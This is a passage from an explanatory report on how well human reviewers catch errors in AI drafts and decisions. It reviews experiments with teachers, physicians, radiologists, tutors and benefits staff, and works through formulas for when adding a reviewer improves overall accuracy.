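An average gap of 1.5 points doesn't show what share of the errors teachers caught. It could mean that every teacher moved the mark halfway, or that half of them corrected it fully and the rest left it alone. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from the university of one of the researchers, says the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction", but the main result concerns the size of the remaining error, not the proportion of teachers who changed the mark.

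The experiment also had no group that marked the same work without seeing a 5. Goulas and colleagues plausibly interpret the pattern of marks as strong anchoring on the number supplied. But some teachers might have given the weak script a 3 or a 4 anyway, to reward effort or a partly right method. Without an unaided group, we can't separate the effect of the 5 from the teachers' own generosity. This doesn't affect the comparison between the labels, since generous teachers were equally likely to get either one.

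Real marking would be harder in that teachers don't normally receive a list of which answers are right, and they mark when they are tired or in a hurry. But the participants had little reason to try hard. They checked only one script, which already had a mark, in a survey with a median length of about seven minutes, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. A teacher whose own student stood to lose three marks might look more closely.

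#### Who deferred, and why

In the harsh version, the AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their technological skills highly. It had no clear effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, or those who felt less confident with technology. Monash Business School presents this as evidence that the most confident users of technology are the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

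That goes further than the evidence. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't differ significantly. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, including age, and advise caution. Only 677 teachers saw the harsh version, so each subgroup is fairly small once split again by label. The result is a good reason not to assume that young, technically confident staff review better, but it doesn't yet justify preferring older reviewers.

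The explanation for the effect is even less certain. After giving their marks, teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. A statistical analysis linked about 73% of the label's effect in the harsh version to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let a strict AI's mark stand because the AI looks competent.

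Yet they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions, although by a smaller margin in the harsh one. If teachers defer more to graders they consider able, they should have corrected more of the AI's error. The ratings are also hard to interpret because teachers gave them after deciding on the marks, and a teacher who had just left a low mark in place may have rated the grader favourably to justify doing so. The effect of the label doesn't depend on whether perceived ability explains it, which would need a separate experiment to test.

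### Errors that are easy or hard to see

The Greek teachers all faced the same kind of mistake, a number that was off by three points. AI drafts also contain other kinds of mistakes, and some are much harder to spot than others.

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and gave them to primary care physicians, who use such drafts in practice to answer patients' online messages. In the simulation, the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, a set-up that closely resembled the draft for approval in Mrs Pugh's council. Some of the errors could have seriously endangered a patient. According to Medical Economics, all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error.

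This sounds like a dreadful catch rate, but it is a different measure. It counts physicians who missed anything, and the more errors each one faces, the more likely a miss becomes. Suppose a physician catches 80% of errors, and that catching one doesn't affect her chance of catching the next. The chance that at least one gets past her is

*1 − 0.8ⁿ,*

where *n* is the number of errors she sees. With four errors that is 59%, and with ten it is 89%. So "all but one" could come from physicians who caught very little, or from fairly careful physicians who faced many errors. It does show that hardly any of them could get through one session without letting a mistake reach a patient, which matters to a clinic that uses these drafts every day.

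The errors included omissions, like those the Home Office's caseworkers would face if a summary left out part of an interview. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, note that Biro's physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors, although one might expect people to miss omissions most often because nothing on the page looks wrong.

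AI checkers lack this ability. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI checker designs on pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one flawed, and recorded how often each checker scored the flawed note lower. The checkers did so 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. A clinic that hopes to replace its human reviewers with a second AI should therefore test it on omissions in particular.

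The physicians caught omissions and other errors at similar rates, but both rates could be low. The result also may not apply to longer material. A reply to a patient is usually short, so a physician can remember the patient's question and notice that the draft hasn't answered it. A caseworker with a summary of a long asylum interview would have to remember or reread far more.

#### Four kinds of wrong figure

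*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives something closer to a true catch rate and breaks it down by type of error. The researchers recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a statement about it, such as that, according to the AI, the company's "Scope 3" emissions in 2020 were 533. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct greenhouse gas emissions, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 the rest of its supply chain.) Participants decided whether the figure was right.

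The researchers wrote these "AI" figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. Experts had already established the true values. Everyone checked ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results. The "AI" figures were wrong in four of those seven.

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| A slip in copying, such as confusing two digits | 82% |
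| A real figure from the table, but for the wrong year or the wrong scope | About 77% |
| A figure that broke one of the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules, such as one that a figure must cover the whole company, appeared at the bottom of every screen. Participants could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the AI's number with the table, without understanding emissions reporting. To find the third kind, they had to apply a rule, and more than two-thirds of participants let it through.

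People also rejected correct figures because they lacked relevant knowledge. The AI's figure for one company, BlackBerry, was correct, but recognising this required knowing that there are two accepted ways to calculate emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly, so the wrongful override rate on that table was 79%.

Across the seven tables, participants gave the right verdict about two-thirds of the time. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so a person who marked every figure as wrong without looking at the tables would have caught every error and scored 57%. The participants were clearly doing some checking, but they scored only about ten percentage points higher than that.

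Beck and colleagues also compared different versions of the task:

- Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. They rejected fewer figures, which meant that they missed more errors but also spoiled fewer right answers. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.
- For some participants, the AI was right on all of the first three tables, and for the rest it was wrong on all three. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the other seven.
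- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. It had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small and most people could not expect to win it.

A participant's general opinion of AI was a stronger predictor than any of these. Sceptics caught more errors than people who viewed AI favourably, but also rejected more correct figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, though more than half of the figures in this test were wrong, which favoured suspicious reviewers. In an office where 95% of drafts are right, extra suspicion would put many more correct drafts at risk of being rejected. The result is also only a correlation, based on the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier.

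People spent an average of 55 seconds both on the screens they got right and on those they got wrong, so the time they took was a poor guide to whether they had judged a particular figure correctly. But people who took longer over the whole task caught more errors, once Beck and colleagues controlled for other differences. So if Nevada timed its referees, each referee's average time might be more informative than the time spent on any one draft.

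The main weakness of the experiment, which the Greek study shares, is that nobody did the task without an AI suggestion. Participants may have missed the rule-based errors because they deferred to the AI, or they may have found the rules confusing and would have chosen the same wrong figure on their own. Benefits officers also have training that online workers lack, and should do better on the rules of their own scheme.

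In other respects the officer has a harder job. The mistake in Mrs Pugh's refusal is like a figure from the wrong column, in that anyone who compares the two statements can find it. But Beck's participants saw the table and the AI's figure on the same screen and were asked directly whether the figure was right, while the officer sees only the finished letter until he opens the file.

### Advice that discriminates

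Discrimination is harder to see in a single file than a wrong savings figure, because any one decision against a woman or a member of a minority may look reasonable. Researchers have therefore tested whether biased advice or people's own biases change the pattern of decisions across many people.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran a series of experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction of how well a schoolteacher would perform, along with a file containing other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If people defer to machines in particular, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert. They did not do so to any significant degree in either the first experiment or its replication.

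The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it confirms what they already believe.

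Reviewers could have a respectable catch rate and still show selective adherence. Suppose an AI wrongly predicts that 100 teachers will fail, half of them minority teachers. If reviewers correct 40 of the 50 errors about majority teachers and 20 of the 50 about minority teachers, the overall catch rate is 60%. An employer that looked only at that rate wouldn't learn that its reviewers corrected errors about majority teachers twice as often.

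It is less clear whether officials behave like this. In a third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, the selective pattern did not appear, and again there was no sign that people favoured the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities' reliance on an algorithm had discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and civil servants might already have differed from the earlier participants before the scandal.

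The researchers also warn against using these results to dismiss automation bias, since officials who work with an algorithm every day may come to trust it more than someone who sees it once in a survey. But their findings and the Greek ones both suggest that in a single encounter, people don't consistently treat advice from an AI more leniently than the same advice from a person.

#### Warned about the bias, and influenced anyway

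*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which the AI was biased. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

The applicants were real people who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a sum of money that was tripled, and could return any amount of it. The professionals were paid more the more sums their chosen applicant had solved, or the more money the applicant had returned.

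The researchers randomly assigned each professional to one of three groups. The first chose without AI. The second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly decided independently of the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

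The generic AI still changed whom the professionals chose. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce their existing nationality bias.

People can reject an AI's advice often and still pass on its bias, because even a weak influence adds up if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose managers make 1,000 choices, each between a man and an equally good woman, and would split them evenly without advice. If an AI recommends the man every time and they follow it in 55% of cases, they will override it 450 times but still choose 550 men and only 450 women.

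An override rate of 45% is far higher than the rate of under 1% in Poland's job centres. Yet the frequent overrides in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not keep the AI's bias out of the results, because the professionals were not targeting the biased advice.

These results don't give a catch rate, because no pair of applicants had a right answer that the professional should have given. An AI that counts gender may still pick the better worker, and most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time than they did by choosing for themselves. A reviewer who sees one pair at a time can't detect the discrimination, which is visible only when someone adds up the choices across many pairs.

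Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low reliance to algorithm aversion, and conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The second conclusion needs some care, because professionals who stated a preference for one gender or nationality tended to choose accordingly about as much with either AI as with none.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for the kind of oversight it tested, in which people made quick choices from short profiles, without meeting the applicants as real recruiters do, and never learned how those choices turned out. In later interviews, some participants doubted that an AI could rate a job interview at all, which could help explain why they ignored its grades. They also said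 they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Why there is no single catch rate

The table sets out the nearest thing to a catch rate from each experiment.

| Experiment | Who took part | What was wrong | Catch rate or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 Greek teachers | A mark three points too low or too high | Low mark: teachers removed 47% of the error on average under an AI label and 54% under a colleague's. High mark: 40% and 36% |
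| Biro and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Errors and omissions in drafted replies to patients | All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | Wrong emissions figures | 82% for copying slips, about 77% for the wrong year or scope, 31% for broken rules |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Participants in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants | A prediction that other evidence contradicted | No catch rate. People followed an algorithm about as readily as a human expert |
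| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals | Advice that favoured men and Germans | No catch rate. People chose the AI's preferred applicant about 55% of the time, whether or not the AI discriminated |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, even if they all measured the same thing, because a catch rate depends on both the reviewers and the mix of errors. If an AI made 90 copying slips and 10 rule violations, participants with the catch rates in Beck's results would find about 77 of the 100 errors. If it made 10 slips and 90 rule violations, the same participants would find about 36. A new version of the AI can suddenly change the mix.

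The tasks also differ. A teacher with a list of right and wrong answers only has to add them up, while a physician has to notice that a sensible-sounding reply is dangerous. In all of these experiments, errors were far more common than a working office would tolerate. Every mark that Goulas's teachers saw was wrong, as were four of the seven figures that counted in Beck's test.

In the earlier example of a council whose AI gets 50 drafts wrong in every 1,000, an officer would see 19 good drafts for each bad one, and so would have less reason to keep looking for mistakes than someone who often finds them. Beck's participants did not become less careful after three right answers in a row, which is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how carefully an officer would check after three months of drafts that are nearly always right.

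## Does adding a human reviewer make decisions more accurate?

A reviewer who catches many of the AI's errors can still make decisions less accurate overall, because reviewers also change some correct outputs. Correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, so overriding even a small share of them can cancel out the benefit of catching many errors.

### Errors removed and errors added

Call the AI's error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the wrongful override rate *w*. After review, some errors remain because the reviewer missed them, and these make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all decisions. Others are new, because the reviewer spoiled a right output, and these make up (1 − *e*)*w*. Together:

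*final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.*

Without review, the error rate is just *e*. So review makes decisions more accurate only when

*e × c > (1 − e) × w.*

The left side is the share of decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer changes from correct to incorrect. The table applies this to 10,000 decisions and a reviewer who catches 40% of errors.

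| AI error rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors without review | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| 5% | 3% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows are equally good, but the top one improves accuracy while the bottom one reduces it. This is because the AI in the bottom row is better, which leaves the reviewer fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to wrongly change. A reviewer with these rates improves accuracy only when the AI gets more than about 2.4% of cases wrong.

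Another way to put the condition is that *c* ÷ *w* must be greater than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. The council officers in the earlier example, who caught 60% of errors and spoiled 2% of right drafts, have a ratio of 30. They reduce 50 errors to 39, which is a real gain but much smaller than a 60% catch rate suggests. (Experiments with planted errors make review look easier than this. When four outputs in seven are wrong, a ratio of 0.75 is enough.)

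The reviewer's rates may also change as the AI improves. Staff who trust a better system will probably override it less, which lowers *w* but also *c*, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. A more accurate AI doesn't automatically make review harmful, but an office can't assume that a reviewer who helped with an earlier system will still help after it improves.

### When one error costs more than another

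The formula counts every error equally, but a wrong refusal can cost someone their home, while a wrong award costs the council some money. In the bottom row of the table, the reviewer removes 40 errors and adds 99. Suppose the 40 were wrong refusals like Mrs Pugh's and the 99 are all wrong awards. Review is then worth having if a wrong refusal does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a wrong award. In general, each side of the condition has to be multiplied by the cost of the errors on that side:

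*e × c × cost of an error removed > (1 − e) × w × cost of an error added.*

This can also count against review. If suspicious officers turned 99 correct awards into refusals, the new errors would be the more harmful kind. An institution that defends review on these grounds therefore needs to know both how many mistakes its reviewers make and in which direction. Some systems limit reviewers to changes in one direction. Spain's VioGén, for example, lets police raise a woman's risk level but not lower it.

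Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that even if an AI is more accurate on average, it may be worth keeping people involved in radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can be extremely harmful, if they reduce the number of those rare errors. But people might reduce the total number of errors and still miss the rare ones.

### The average across experiments

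Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons. To combine results as different as diagnoses and house-price forecasts, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

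People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall was 0.27 when the task was to choose between fixed options, such as awarding or refusing a claim. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19, though this could have been chance.

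For an institution that already has an AI and is considering a reviewer, the useful comparison is between the AI with a reviewer and the AI alone. When the AI was better than people, adding people lowered performance by an average of 0.54. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by an average of 0.46, so it outperformed the AI alone by more than that.

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

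| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 bird photographs wrong, and people working with it got ten wrong. They must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors (63%). With the hotel reviews, people added four more errors per 100 than they removed. For example, if they corrected nine of the AI's 27 errors, they also changed 13 of its 73 right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

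In more than 95% of the systems in this analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That description fits both using the AI's input as an optional aid and treating it as a draft to approve, so the averages can't show which works better.

#### An update for generative AI

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

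The second figure is less certain, because few experiments test the AI alone. It is based on 171 comparisons from 54 experiments, and shrinks to 0.20 without eight unusual ones. The automated method could also have introduced mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had a second AI from a different model family do the same. The second AI agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the full-paper decisions, and found no wrong numbers in its sample. These checks are reassuring, but the samples were small. The similarity to the 2024 result is better evidence that the shortfall isn't peculiar to older AI.

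#### Is the average too pessimistic?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. In those, the combination of person and AI did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (0.12), while in the others it did slightly worse (−0.17).

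Neither figure clearly differs from zero. In experiments where the AI explained its answers, the figures were further apart, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. But no experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about those ten papers could explain the difference.

This is a good reason not to treat the average as a limit on what people can achieve, but a weaker reason to expect better results from an ordinary benefits office. An officer who approves a wrong refusal usually hears nothing more unless the claimant appeals, so he is more like the participants who got no feedback.

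Some human-AI combinations do outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), a study of 667 people, those who answered questions with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People also did better with GPT-4o than without it on questions that it could not solve alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

### Tutors who caught more errors and scored lower

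*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports enough detail to put real numbers into the formula. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judged whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise, which credits something specific the student did rather than just saying "good job". Experienced tutors and a learning scientist had already settled the right answers. Each participant judged 20 messages without AI and several more sets of 20 with it, and the AI was right about 16 in each set.

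Without AI, the two groups were right about 70% and 71% of the time. With AI, they were right 70% to 77% of the time, depending on the group and how the AI's advice was displayed. The AI alone would have been right 80% of the time. The advice therefore seemed to help people a little, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone would have been.

The next table covers the version in which participants saw only the AI's verdict, without an explanation. The wrongful override rates are calculated from the published accuracy and over-reliance figures.

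| | Trained tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 34% | 25% |
| Wrongful override rate | 21% | 13% |
| Final error rate (AI alone: 20%) | 30% | 26% |

To improve accuracy when an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a reviewer has to be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to change a right one to a wrong one, but neither group was even twice as likely.

The tutors caught more errors than the online workers but were less accurate overall, because they also rejected more good advice. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance in this version, but the online workers were significantly more accurate across all versions combined. An employer that tested both groups only with deliberately planted errors would have picked the tutors.

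The AI's mistakes also fell on messages that people found hard. Without the AI, the tutors judged only about 48% of those messages correctly, and seeing the wrong verdict reduced this to 34%. So they would probably have misjudged most of the messages they got wrong with the AI even without it.

Participants spent about six or seven seconds on each message in this version, and their answers had no consequences. An officer with 20 minutes and a file of evidence should do better. But the officer's AI may also be wrong far less than 20% of the time, which would make its decisions harder to improve on.

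### Radiologists who had something to add

The tutors and the AI saw the same message, so the tutors' only advantage was their judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested people who also had better information. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 real patients. The AI estimated the chance of disease from the X-ray alone. The radiologists saw the X-ray and, depending on the condition, the AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither.

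Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five specialist radiologists as the right answer. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that average.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its estimates and theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Yet seeing the AI's estimate did not improve their accuracy on average, even though it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's.

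Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's estimate made radiologists more accurate when it gave a disease a very low probability, but less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own view. Suppose a faint shadow worries a radiologist and also leads the AI to give a higher probability of disease. She may take the estimate as a second piece of evidence and become more worried, although it adds little to what she has already seen.

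Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should handle each case, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. The best arrangement assigned most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using AI. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment, many more cases would go to a radiologist using AI. The experiment tested AI as an aid, with radiologists giving their own estimates rather than approving a finished report. Someone approving a report would still have to work out how much the AI's assessment adds to their own.

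Their model also allows for one type of error being worse than the other. A radiologist should recommend follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed disease. If missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, she should recommend follow-up for any patient whose chance of disease is above 20%. Most patients just above that threshold are healthy, so a simple count of errors will make a radiologist who follows the rule appear to repeatedly override correct "no disease" results.

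### More people used the algorithm, but changed it for the worse

Review might improve decisions indirectly, if people are more willing to use a good algorithm when they can correct it. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH Zurich in autumn 2021 and summarise the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could choose help from either a statistical model or other people's estimates. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

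When students had to accept the recommendation as it stood, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, this rose by seven percentage points. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. (For predictions based on the algorithm's advice alone, the drop was not statistically significant.)

The students were also less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them less when they did. Error here means how far a recommendation is from the truth, so a reviewer who makes many small improvements but leaves the worst cases alone may do little good. The students saw only a short profile, which gave them little chance of recognising a large error.

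Using an AI's answers more often can make up for some loss of accuracy, but not much. Suppose officers are wrong in 10% of cases when they work alone, and an AI is wrong in 5%. If officers use the AI's answer in 66% of cases, the overall error rate is 6.7%. If letting them adjust the answer raises use to 73%, the overall rate stays below 6.7% only if the adjusted answers are wrong in less than about 5.5% of cases, half a percentage point above the AI's own error rate.

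### AI-assisted and AI-led teams

All of these experiments compare a person and an AI working together with a person or an AI working alone. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing AI as an aid with AI that takes the lead. At seven events in 2024, Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to check a published social science paper by reproducing its main results, looking for errors in its code or data, and proposing further tests.

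Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to give ChatGPT the paper, code and data and follow its guidance.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
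| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams did much better than the AI-led teams at reproducing results and found more major errors. But they were no better than the teams without AI at reproducing results, and found fewer than half as many major errors. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance.

The gap in major errors between the human-only and AI-assisted teams warrants some caution. Some of the papers contained errors that the organisers already knew about, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of these they missed. Across all 103 teams, experts with most of a day to spend on one paper missed an average of about 85% of the known errors.

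The rules also forbade the AI-led teams to read the paper or look at the code and data themselves, so they weren't full reviewers. A council that copied this arrangement would ask an officer to approve Mrs Pugh's refusal without opening her bank statements. The experiment is good evidence against putting people in charge of an AI without letting them see the source material. It doesn't show how AI-led teams would have done if they could have checked the AI's work against the paper.

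The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound. With a better model, the AI-led teams would probably reproduce more results. But whether their members would notice the remaining failures depends on what the rules let them see.

### AI flags for food-benefit payments

AI can also check a decision that a person has already made. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits' cost. The rate is the sum of a state's overpayments and underpayments, divided by the benefits it issued.

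In the simulation, a caseworker first decides the claim. A second member of staff can then check it before any money goes out. Chohlas-Wood compares three ways to direct these checks:

- *Risk scores* pick out cases that are likely to contain an error, and staff search chosen parts of each case.
- *AI flags* point to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a payslip, and staff check that item.
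- *Combined review* has staff check the flags first, in order of risk, and then search cases that have no flags.

The simulation uses real federal records of payment errors, but no AI system read any case files and no staff reviewed any flags. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. He also assumes that when staff search a given part of a case without a flag, they correct the errors there half the time.

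Under these assumptions, 27 states (counting the District of Columbia as one) start at or above 6%. Risk scores alone bring 25 of them below 6%, AI flags alone bring 19, and combined review brings 26. Among the states where both risk scores alone and combined review succeed, the typical state would pay about seven times as much for review based on risk scores alone as for combined review.

The AI flags 80% of visible errors. If staff correct 80% of the errors it flags, they fix 64% of all visible errors. If they correct 60%, they fix 48%.

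| Assumed success in correcting a flagged error | Visible errors corrected | States below 6% with AI flags alone | States below 6% with combined review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 64% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 80% | 21 | 27 |

At 60%, combined review reaches fewer states than risk scores alone, which still reach 25, because a flagged case gets no further search and any error the check misses stays in the payment. Combined review still costs less in most states where both work. If staff succeeded in 80% of unflagged searches instead of the assumed half, risk scores alone would reach all 27 states and would typically cost 2.8 times as much as combined review, instead of seven times.

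The number of states rises only from 19 with AI flags alone to 21 with perfect human correction, because many payment errors leave no trace in the file. For example, if a claimant never mentions a second job, neither the AI nor the reviewer can find the resulting error in the file.

In the simulation, staff can fail to correct an error, but they never turn a right payment into a wrong one, so *w* is zero and review can't make payments less accurate. This assumption matters little for flagged cases as long as most flags identify real errors. Out of 100 flags, staff would correct 64 errors, and even if they wrongly acted on half of the 20 false flags, they would add only ten errors. The assumption matters more when staff search unflagged cases, because they spend much of their time on entries that are already right.

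A state that did this in practice would need to measure both rates, and would need figures beyond the official error rate. The federal records cover only households that receive benefits, so they leave out families whose applications the state wrongly refused.

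## Why do reviewers miss errors, and which changes help?

A benefits agency may find that its reviewers miss half of the AI's mistakes. Telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help much, because the cause may be the order in which they see information, the time they have or what is on their screens. The table lists the main causes and the changes that researchers and regulators have proposed for each.

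| Why reviewers miss errors | Proposed change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| They see the AI's answer first | Judge first, or separately from the AI | A full human judgement on every case |
| Errors are rare and attention drifts | Seeded errors and shorter batches | Staff time spent on invented cases |
| They have too many cases | Selective review | Errors in the cases nobody reviews |
| They can't see the evidence | Show the source documents | Slower review |
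| Disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing | Ask for reasons either way, and protect people who override | Extra work on every approval |
| Their skill fades | Regular cases without AI | Slower work on those cases |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These differences somewhat exaggerate the harm from wrong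 suggestions, because the right ones may have helped.

One possible remedy is to have reviewers make a provisional judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites two experiments, by Green and Chen and by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people followed the recommendation less often when they did this than when they saw it at the start.

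Even people with their own view move towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' AI-aided estimates fell on average about halfway between their independent estimates and the AI's. An expert who would have said 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically end up near 50%. Worryingly, the experts moved towards the AI whether this made their estimates better or worse, though moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as good as the expert. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

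It also matters whether reviewers commit to a decision or only to the facts behind it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists sometimes saw a wrong AI estimate of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly, they still changed their plan for the patient to fit the AI's estimate. Mrs Pugh's officer should therefore write down "award" or "refuse", as well as the figure for her savings, before he sees the draft.

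### Keeping the two judgements apart

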